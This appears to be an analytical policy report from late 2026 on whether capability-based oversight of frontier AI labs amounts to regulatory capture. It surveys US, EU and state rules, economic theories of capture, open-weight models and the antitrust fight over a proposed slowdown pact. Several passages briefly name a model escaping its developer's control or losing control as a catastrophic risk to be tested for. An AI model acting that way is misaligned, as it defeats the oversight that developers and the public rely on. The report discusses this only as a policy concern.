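# Regulatory capture and government control in the oversight of frontier AI

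## What capability oversight and regulatory capture are

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The foreign developers people most often compare with them are DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France. All three have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter.

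Capability oversight means rules that require testing, reporting, auditing or approval based on what a model can do, regardless of how people use it. These rules bind the model's developer, sometimes before anyone outside the company has used the model, whereas a law against biased hiring software binds the employer who runs it. The European Union has had binding capability rules since August 2025 and California since January 2026. Members of Congress have proposed several more.

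Critics of capability oversight raise two different objections. Some argue that the rules protect the companies they are meant to restrain, because only a handful of firms can afford to comply. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which regulation is steered towards the interest of the regulated industry, or part of it, and away from the public interest. Others fear the government more than the firms. They worry that a state that can test and block a model may end up deciding what the lab builds, and that if the lab leads the world, one country could come to hold the most advanced AI alone.

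### How oversight works, step by step

The FRONTIER Act contains every step, from the threshold to the power to block. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. It is still a bill and is not yet binding.

Such rules use a threshold to determine whom they cover. Because nobody can know what a model will do before it exists, legislators base the threshold on the amount of computation used in training. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill sets it at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks by the time it deploys the model, and must tell the government about critical safety incidents such as stolen model weights or loss of control. The bill then sorts developers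 into tiers by revenue and spending on AI development. A company counts as "large" if it and its affiliates have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For "very large" companies, the thresholds are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

Computation becomes a less reliable proxy for capability over time, because engineers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less of it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise its thresholds but not lower them. If a developer reached frontier performance with a tenth of the usual computation, it could stay outside the law until Congress acted.

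Large developers must also write, publish and follow a risk assessment framework. It sets out how the company decides that a model has a dangerous capability, and what it does about that before releasing the model or using it in-house. The bill covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model helping someone develop a biological weapon would count, as would a model escaping its developer's control.

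Labs and the outside testers they hire do most of the testing. The federal government also has testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. They work under voluntary agreements with developers and examine national security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

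The annual audit in the FRONTIER Act checks only whether a large developer has complied with its own framework, as judged by a third party. A lab with an easy framework would pass, so the bill also has the Under Secretary set minimum requirements. Very large developers must also retain an independent verification organisation, a federally licensed private body that judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The test is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves a lot of room for judgement. The drafters evidently had capture in mind, since a verifier must demonstrate its independence from the AI industry to get a licence and loses the licence if it stops being independent. Congress's own auditors would also report on the matter every year, but the lab still picks its verifier.

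The last step is the power to block. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, and the Secretary would bear the burden of proof in a hearing. Developers could otherwise release a model without an official's approval, which a clearance regime would require. The Trump administration was considering a clearance regime in May 2026, as the National Law Review noted, and the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett likened it to the review of new medicines.

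### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Who falls under it | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | All providers, with a stricter tier that the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation for all; in the stricter tier also model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | Duties apply since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
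| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with the heavier duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Published framework, transparency reports, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, again with a $500 million revenue line | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the largest models | Transparency duties like those of California and New York, plus independent audits | Legislature passed it by early June 2026 |
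| California SB 813, as introduced | Developers that opt in | Certification by a private body with state approval, in return for protection in lawsuits | Introduced in 2025 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that agree | Early government access to new models | President signed it on 2 June 2026 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six signatory companies | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor, a board committee | Voluntary, since 29 September 2026 |
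| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Reports, framework, audit, licensed verifier, emergency orders | In House committee |

The compute thresholds differ, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations falls in the EU's stricter tier but outside California's law. The revenue tests differ too. SB 53's heavier duties apply only once a lab earns $500 million a year. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors used the same figure in the draft they circulated in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), and then replaced it with the lower revenue figure and the spending test. This change matters for the argument about start-ups because the newer version would cover a young company with wealthy backers and few customers, though not one that cannot raise a billion dollars.

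Enforcement differs as well. Under the EU Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. SB 53 grants no such power, but the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Illinois added the outside audit, which the IAPP's *A view from DC* called the bill's main distinguishing feature. SB 813 was based on private certifiers competing for labs' business under state supervision, and the licensed verifiers in the federal bill closely resemble them.

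The federal executive has so far relied on companies' consent. The June order sets up a voluntary framework with developers, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the September Accord, which mentions that its measures could later become law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The Accord names no common auditor or test. The companies have agreed to meet regularly and work out the standards among themselves, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so they will set the standards for their own oversight.

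Congress may change this. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). Pending bills lapse when the old Congress ends in January, so sponsors will have to refile them. The FRONTIER Act as filed would stop states from imposing new duties of their own on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as examples of its targets. According to a Politico report cited in the roundup, Trahan is now reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

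Other proposals go further. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu plans an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the technical means to shut down their systems. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would have NIST lead model testing. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable NIST standards and independent audits before release, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Most of these proposals need 60 Senate votes and the signature of a president whose administration has opposed binding safety mandates.

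### What counts as capture

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, is the classic statement of the idea. It treats regulation as a good with buyers and sellers. An industry wants things only the state can give: subsidies, control over who may enter the market, curbs on substitute products, and help keeping prices up. Politicians want votes and money. A small industry usually outbids a large public because each firm has millions at stake, while each citizen stands to lose only a few dollars and would spend more than that learning about the regulation. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it works mainly for their benefit. He expected every industry with enough political power to use that power against new entrants.

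Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, applies this idea to AI in *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026). He argues that rules written for a particular technology entrench the incumbents, who are organised enough to shape them, and that the general law of torts, contracts and fraud could deal with most AI harms. His case rests on legal history and public choice theory, so it gives a reason to expect capture but does not establish whether any particular AI statute is an example of it.

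Sam Peltzman, in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), asked how much an industry actually gets. His regulator wants political support, M. Support falls when the price p that consumers pay goes up, and rises with the industry's profit π, which itself depends on the price: π = f(p). The regulator lets the price rise until the support gained from the industry just offsets the support lost among consumers:

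M_π · f′(p) = −M_p

Here M_π is the extra support from one more dollar of profit, and M_p, which is negative, is the change in support from a one-dollar increase in price. Both sides are therefore positive, so f′(p) is also positive, and a slightly higher price would still increase profit. A monopolist would keep raising the price until f′(p) reached zero. Peltzman's regulator stops earlier, so the industry gets part of what it wanted. On this view, an AI regulator who answers to large labs, start-ups and worried voters would give something to each. Size tiers like those in the FRONTIER Act look like such a bargain, but they are also roughly what a regulator who cared only about risk would write.

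Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983) added the point about allies, using laws that banned Sunday alcohol sales as its example. Baptists wanted the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers wanted them because they sold more when legal sellers were closed. The Baptists argued for the ban in public and helped police it, the bootleggers quietly profited, and politicians could please both groups, which didn't need to conspire or even talk. The idea is useful for understanding coalitions, though economists have never tested it systematically, and it doesn't show whether the Baptists were right about alcohol. With AI, one company can play both roles, since the company that warns of catastrophe may also gain from the rule.

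Capture is easy to allege. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets out what an allegation needs. The accuser has to state what the public interest required, openly enough for others to dispute it. The accuser also needs evidence that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended the move and did enough to have plausibly caused it. Showing that the industry benefited is not enough, since a seat-belt law also benefits a carmaker that already fits seat belts. The book also distinguishes strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence makes a rule worse but the public still gains from having it. Most people who complain about capture in AI rules don't say which they mean, although the remedy for strong capture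 is repeal and the remedy for weak capture is repair.

### Entrenchment and dilution

Stigler had in mind firms that use the state to keep other firms out. This report calls that entrenchment, meaning capture in which rules raise the cost of entry or competition and so protect established firms. This happens mostly because fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a smaller firm's revenue. If compliance costs $20 million a year regardless of company size, that is 0.4% of revenue for a lab earning $5 billion and 40% for one earning $50 million.

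One possible case is from August 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House to clarify how the government would regulate frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported that the government kept its rulebook private and that smaller labs were unhappy about it. Start-ups cannot prepare for criteria they haven't seen, while the companies at the meeting probably have a fair idea of them. The effect fits entrenchment, but Carpenter and Moss's standard also requires evidence that the companies caused the secrecy. That evidence is missing, and the government may well have its own reasons for keeping tests for cyberweapons secret.

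Dilution, which Carpenter calls corrosive capture, is capture in which firms weaken, delay or block rules that would have bound them. The June executive order may be an example. Its final text encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to a model before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Defense One reported the change under the headline *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). But the shorter window is dilution only if the labs brought it about, and the change alone doesn't show that they did.

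The two kinds of capture should lead firms to lobby for opposite things. A firm that wants entrenchment needs the rule to exist and to hurt its rivals more than itself, so it should ask for mandatory duties, licences, and thresholds low enough to cover the companies trailing it. A firm that wants dilution should ask for voluntary commitments, later dates, auditors it chooses, and thresholds too high to cover it. One company can do both by backing a bill in public while working to soften its clauses in private, but there should then be evidence of both in the record.

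Lobbying evidence is less useful for distinguishing entrenchment from sincerity. CNA's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* reported that in June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models and not to block state laws unless it passed a rigorous federal one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed five rules along those lines on 30 November, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Requests like these are hard to reconcile with an attempt to dilute regulation, but they could come from a company that wants to burden its competitors or from one that believes its own warnings. The details of a lab's position are better evidence than its general stance, especially whether it supports thresholds that bind it and exempt smaller rivals.

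### Government control and single-nation monopoly

Government control is the state's power to decide what a lab trains, releases or refuses, whether through a shareholding, a veto, a contract or legal compulsion. There is no sharp line between oversight and control. For example, an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would give one cabinet member some of this power for 90 days at a time, subject to the courts. The bill would also limit the power, because such an order would be the only way any federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

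A single-nation monopoly exists when one state, directly or through its companies, alone commands the most capable AI and can keep others from matching it. A government could run its country's best lab outright without having such a monopoly, because foreign developers might catch up within months. A country could also hold a monopoly through private firms that its government barely influences. Anyone who argues that government control of a lab would lead to monopoly therefore has to show that it would widen the country's lead or turn an existing lead into a means of shutting others out.

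Maintaining a national lead in AI is already official American policy. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal efforts so that the United States "continues to lead the World" (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). It reports directly to the president and his chief of staff. Its other leaders are a senior Pentagon technology official, the head of the federal personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Because the commission enforces competition law, Ferguson is now both one of the officials responsible for keeping the American AI market open and a leader of the effort to keep American AI ahead.

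## The case that oversight protects the leading labs

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser in 2025 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, has been making the entrenchment argument for over a year. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*), and he blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. In August 2026 he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but it doesn't answer Sacks's complaint about newcomers, because an industry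 can thrive while they stay out of it.

The conservative commentator Erick Erickson uses the history of airline regulation to argue that oversight protects the leading labs. In a Townhall column that he says Anthropic's model Claude wrote with only a few edits from him, he notes that the Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new trunk carriers in 40 years. The board did entrench existing airlines, but it is an awkward comparison for AI testing because it decided which airlines could fly which routes and at what fares. Capability oversight looks more like the work of the separate agency that, from 1958, certified that aircraft were safe.

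Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups, gives the starkest version of this case. He said in late 2024 that Biden administration officials had told him AI would be left to two or three big companies working closely with the government, and that he should not fund AI start-ups because the government would not allow them. In remarks quoted by PJ Media, Andreessen, who said he was paraphrasing, described a government "cocoon" that would shield the chosen companies from competition and dictate what they did. This is one participant's memory of private meetings, and he has money in the kind of company such a policy would hurt. No federal rule reserving AI for chosen companies followed. His account is more useful as an illustration of what people who hold this view fear, which is that the labs will accept government control in return for protection.

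The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, sets out the argument most fully, and its version doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. It argues that the public is afraid of AI, so lawmakers want to act, but they don't understand the technology and ask the companies that do. Those companies face fierce competition and would like less of it, so they recommend rules they can afford. Safety advocates support the rules for moral reasons, while smaller firms and firms that don't exist yet aren't represented. R Street grants that many of the advocates are sincere and that some people in the industry share their concerns, but it holds that the rules would still favour incumbents.

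In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), published in the journal *AI & Society*, the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues that regulating AI for safety carries a serious risk of capture. Like Dickinson's argument from legal history, his applies to AI statutes in general. Whether it fits a particular statute depends on claims about costs, motives and knowledge that readers can examine separately.

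### Compliance as a fixed cost

Testing a model for dangerous capabilities costs about the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Writing a risk framework and undergoing an audit also cost a small company almost as much as a large one. If these duties cost every covered lab, say, $10 million a year, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a lab earning $20 billion and 20% for one earning $50 million. The smaller lab would also have to find the money before it had many customers.

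Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, writes in *Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that Anthropic has enough staff to comply with complex regulations, but a ten-person start-up doesn't. He asks readers to imagine makers of brand-name drugs designing the approval process for generics and making it so expensive that no generic reaches the market.

The ten-person start-up doesn't train models with 10²⁶ operations, so almost everything it builds falls under the thresholds. A company that does exceed them has raised a great deal of money. The FRONTIER Act's spending test for large developers works out at about $333 million a year, and the hypothetical $10 million would be 3% of that. Revenue is the wrong measure for a young lab because investors, rather than customers, fund most of its work.

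The burden of delay is harder to dismiss. If an official review holds up a release by three months, a company with one model has nothing new to sell in that time, while a company with ten products carries on. The effect is worse in a field where a model can be out of date within a year. But the length of the delay depends on the kind of rule. A duty to publish a report at release delays very little, while a clearance regime like the one the administration was considering in May could delay a release a lot. People who argue that oversight entrenches the leading labs often treat the two kinds of rule as the same.

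Erickson would rather rely on liability. He argues that audits are a fixed cost that a large company absorbs easily, while liability grows with what a product does and so would cost Anthropic more than a start-up. Sacks also accuses the labs of wanting an approval process that supersedes product liability. They have a point on competition, because a company with few customers will usually face few lawsuits. But a lab worth $50 million knows in advance that it can't pay for $1 billion of damage, so liability deters least when a small company has a dangerous model. It also pays out only after the harm. Relying on it would therefore leave a serious gap in protection against the catastrophic risks these bills address.

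### Raising rivals' costs

In "Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman gave the standard explanation of why a company would ask for a rule that costs it money. A firm can profit from a cost that falls on its whole industry if the cost falls harder on its rivals. The rivals charge more or produce less, and the firm can then raise its own price or take their customers. Unlike a price war, this doesn't require the firm to lose money for years in the hope of driving a rival out. In one of their examples, from coal mining, large mechanised companies were accused of agreeing to high union wages because the wages would hurt small mines that used more labour.

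The condition is simple. Say a lab sells a quantity Q, the rule raises its own total costs by ΔC, and the squeeze on rivals lets it raise its price by ΔP without losing sales. It gains if

Q × ΔP > ΔC

The hypothetical lab, with $20 billion in revenue and $10 million in compliance costs, could cover those costs by raising prices 0.05%.

Or suppose the price stays the same, the $50 million rival closes, and all of its customers move to the large lab, which keeps half of the new revenue as profit. That is $25 million against a cost of $10 million, so the large lab comes out $15 million ahead. A company that size would hardly notice the gain, let alone lobby for it. The gain would be significant only if the rule removed dozens of small rivals, weakened a big one, or stopped a small one that was going to become big. Eric Miller has the last possibility in mind when he notes that Anthropic itself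 was once a small firm. It is also the hardest to check, because nobody can identify the companies that would have grown without the rule.

Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies the idea to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with nearly the access of an employee. Anthropic has committed to having them and wants governments to require them at other frontier companies. Il Foglio calls this the classic model of raising rivals' costs, since a constraint that a company accepts alone becomes an advantage only when the state imposes it on everyone else. The description is accurate, but a company that sincerely thought a safeguard was necessary and expensive would ask for the same thing, because it wouldn't want to lose business to competitors who skip it. To tell the two motives apart, one would have to know whether evaluators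 cost trailing labs more, relative to their resources, than they cost Anthropic.

If a rule's burden instead rises with capability, it falls most heavily on the leader and the followers catch up. Amodei made this argument in an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker in August 2026. He said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors, with revenue exemptions, lighter tests for models behind the frontier, and a slower pace for the best models only. He is an interested party, so his description is weak evidence, but anyone can check it against the text of a bill. A rule that binds only American companies would also leave DeepSeek and Alibaba free to take the customers that American start-ups lose, so an American lab hoping for protection from competition would have to count on the government to keep the Chinese companies out too.

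The critics disagree about how competitive the market is. R Street describes a contestable market in which the lead has passed among five or six companies, about ten more are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. Sacks says that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and that, by their own claims, their lead is growing. Each account supports part of the critics' argument and weakens another part. In a contestable market, the leaders have a strong motive to seek protection, but no company can be sure it will still be among the leaders when that protection takes effect. Two companies that are pulling away from their rivals can expect to benefit from protection, but they have less reason to seek it.

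### Who knows enough to write the rules

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at R Street, thinks incumbents often write AI regulation. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, by a colleague, summarizes his view that lawmakers without expertise turn to the firms they mean to regulate, and the resulting rules also protect those firms from competition. According to the think tank's longer analysis, a company with better information than the legislature can suggest how a law should define a "developer" or a "covered model", and the definition determines who bears the law's costs. Large incumbents have also already paid for lobbyists and trade associations, whereas the founder of a future start-up doesn't yet know that she has an interest to defend.

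In his Senate testimony of May 2023, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, recommended an agency that would license powerful AI systems and could revoke those licences. Bruce Yandle, who developed the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory, wrote in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* that Altman might well be altruistic, but that a sheltered market could give OpenAI a head start in setting standards for everyone else. Yandle was particularly worried about a permanent forum of companies, officials and interest groups, because competitors would learn what the others were building and stop trying to surprise them. Congress never created the licensing agency. The White House Accord, whose signatories meet regularly, comes closer to the forum Yandle described.

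The gap in knowledge is real and will give companies influence, but it doesn't show what they will use that influence for. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* draws on interviews with 17 experts about how industry captures AI policy. The experts mostly worried about capture that would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some policy goals over others. Agenda-setting came up as a channel of influence in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, and information management in nine. Most of these concerns are about diluting regulation. A lab that knows more than its regulator can use that advantage to write a rule that hurts start-ups, but it can more easily argue that a proposed test is premature.

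Regulators can also become better informed. Mandatory testing and incident reports partly exist so that officials can find out what labs know without taking their word for it, and the interview study recommends building technical expertise in government and funding research that doesn't depend on industry. R Street would instead leave most AI governance to competing private bodies, modeled on insurers and credit-rating agencies, arguing that a body that certified unsafe models would lose its reputation and its customers. Credit-rating agencies are a poor example, because before the 2008 financial crisis they took fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated and gave top ratings to many securities that then failed.

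### Open-weight models

A company that sells access to a closed model keeps the model on its own servers, so it can see what people ask, refuse some requests, suspend accounts, fix flaws quickly and, if necessary, switch the model off. A company that publishes the weights gives up these controls. Other people can run the model on their own machines without the developer seeing how they use it, retrain it to remove its safeguards, and keep their copies even if the developer deletes the original.

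A closed lab can meet a duty to monitor use or withdraw a model by paying for some staff and software. An open-weight developer can't do either once the weights are public, so it can comply only by not publishing. An exemption for small firms would leave larger open-weight developers with the same problem. This is the most concrete case for the entrenchment argument, because open-weight models are also the cheapest substitute for what OpenAI and Anthropic sell. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* suggests that they may be the greatest long-term competitive threat to both companies. Eric Miller predicts that restrictions would force business users to buy access from a company like Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, whose company would lose from such rules, presented widely available AI in July 2026 as a safeguard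 against a future run by a handful of companies and governments. Companies' positions don't always match their business models, since Axios also reports that OpenAI backs investment in open AI while selling closed models.

Defenders of these duties answer that if nobody can recall a model after release, someone should test it thoroughly beforehand. That is a good argument about risk, but a justified rule can still help the incumbents. Better drafting removes part of the problem. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, required developers to be able to shut down a model but limited the duty to copies under their own control. Amodei says he wants to leave room for open-weight models and supports testing them when they get closer to the frontier. He also doubts that they spread power very far, since the people with the most chips can do the most with a free model.

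Tests before release are mostly neutral between open and closed models, but they can favor closed ones in one way. An evaluator can reasonably pass a closed model that is capable of providing dangerous information if its safeguards reliably block that information and the company monitors for attempts to bypass them. Those safeguards offer little protection in an open-weight model, because users can retrain it, so the evaluator has to judge it by what it can do without them. A closed model could therefore pass a test that an equally capable open-weight model would fail. Whether this is unfair depends on whether the danger is real at that level of capability, which is a technical question that neither side can settle with its theory of regulation.

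### The antitrust dispute of September 2026

The argument changed in September 2026, when the leading labs proposed to slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) set out three steps: embedded evaluators; coordination among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress; and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. A footnote, quoted in Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, mentions government mediation or antitrust waivers. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Evan Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the plan within hours.

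Sacks answered the next day in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He told the two companies to go ahead and slow down, since they were the frontier and needed nobody's permission, and to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". He also objected to sending evaluators to police competitors who weren't at the frontier, and questioned how independent those evaluators were. If the labs made slowing down conditional on their preferred regulation, he wrote, everyone would know it was another attempt at regulatory capture.

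American competition law does make the labs' problem a real one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including price fixing and agreements to restrict output, as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without that weighing. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a joint pause looks like an output restriction, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products. Safety might not work as a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978, engineers who had banned competitive bidding among themselves told the Supreme Court that price competition would endanger the public. The court called this argument a frontal assault on the basic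 policy of the Act.

The labs' legal risk depends on how a slowdown is arranged. If each lab decides for itself to slow down, there is no agreement and little risk. If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal pact, but one lab's failed test still stops another lab's product. A formal pact is the riskiest because, as Felstead points out, the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating, are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement exists. A lab can let in embedded evaluators without consulting its competitors, as Holland & Knight notes, so the cartel charge applies to Amodei's second step but not his first.

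Sacks's advice to just do it therefore works only if each company acts alone. A lab that slows down by itself may lose its lead to the next one, which is why Anthropic has said it would expect to pause only if others verifiably did too. Sacks's post also says that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is for the two companies "to agree not to build it", but section 1 covers agreements of this kind.

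The risk of a lawsuit materialised in less than a week, when four consumers filed a class action in California on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and the response to it as acceptance. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption, and a day later his policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present this as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their allegations are unproven, and a court may decide that executives praising an essay is not a contract, but the case shows why a company's lawyers would want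 a waiver first.

Antitrust specialists disagree about how such a case should end. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. He thinks the law protects them as ancillary restraints, meaning limits that serve a wider legitimate collaboration. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the labs created their own problem by announcing a slowdown, because reduced output is the first thing a competition economist looks for. They could have announced joint work on safety protocols and let slower releases follow from it. Shared safety standards carry a risk too, because companies can treat them as a maximum rather than a minimum. Clubic recalls a European case in which carmakers that had worked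 together on cleaning exhaust gases then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion.

Officials have done little to clear this up. The antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to the newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel*. When AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

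Some of the harshest critics of the exemption want more regulation. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse but proposes a structure for safety talks. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, noting that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Felstead, who is more sympathetic to the labs, also opposes a general exemption. He thinks the cleanest solution is a statute requiring developers to stop at defined capability thresholds, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation that include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. A law like that would remove most of the antitrust problem, but it would also give Sacks's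 side a stronger reason to ask who wrote it.

The cartel charge and the entrenchment charge are also harder to reconcile than Sacks suggests. When a cartel cuts its output, the companies outside it usually benefit, because they can serve the customers it neglects. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down and nobody else had to, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek would gain ground. The slowdown would protect the leaders only if the government also held back the companies behind them. Amodei says his preferred version wouldn't constrain companies that are catching up, and the text of a statute would show whether it did.

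### What the argument has to show

A lab's support for a rule proves little about its motive, and R Street itself mentions another possible motive, the fear of a worse rule if the lab stays silent. Anyone who claims that a rule entrenches the leading labs therefore has to identify the clause responsible and a plausible challenger it holds back. The leaders must also gain more from that challenger's difficulties than they lose under the rule, including from any delay to their own best models.

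Carpenter and Moss's standard on causation is met only if a leading lab asked for that clause or opposed an exemption from it, and legislators acted as a result. A less restrictive clause must also have been able to address the risk about as well, since otherwise a regulator free of industry influence might have written the same thing.

A duty to withdraw published weights would easily pass the tests on cost, but no one who makes the argument has yet produced a draft in which a leading lab asked for that duty when a narrower one would have been enough. The companies plainly did ask for the antitrust exemption, but proponents of the argument still have to show that it would hurt anyone trying to catch up with those companies.

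## The case that oversight can bind the leading labs without protecting them

Supporters of binding rules can accept that a fixed duty burdens a small company more than a large one, so they propose exempting small companies. The harms that worry them most, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, should appear first in the most capable models, which cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to build. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten American companies that build such models.

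In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, gives two more reasons to begin with these companies. He argues that officials who watch the leading labs can see what many more people, including criminals, will soon be able to do. He also argues that because there are so few labs, the state can follow their work without first building a large agency.

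The preview doesn't last long. Ball expects a capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within a year, so a dangerous capability first developed at a regulated lab will soon reach exempt companies. Defenders of the exemption have to explain what happens once those companies have it.

### What Amodei proposed in June and November 2026

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly asked for transparency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 which tests would matter, so an early law could have locked in the wrong ones. He says Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary policy, where a rigid list of requirements can mean that 95% of the compliance work goes to things that matter very little.

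By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, and he compared frontier models to aircraft. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed, but only over those four risks and with protections against political favouritism. Labs would also have to guard their model weights and report incidents promptly.

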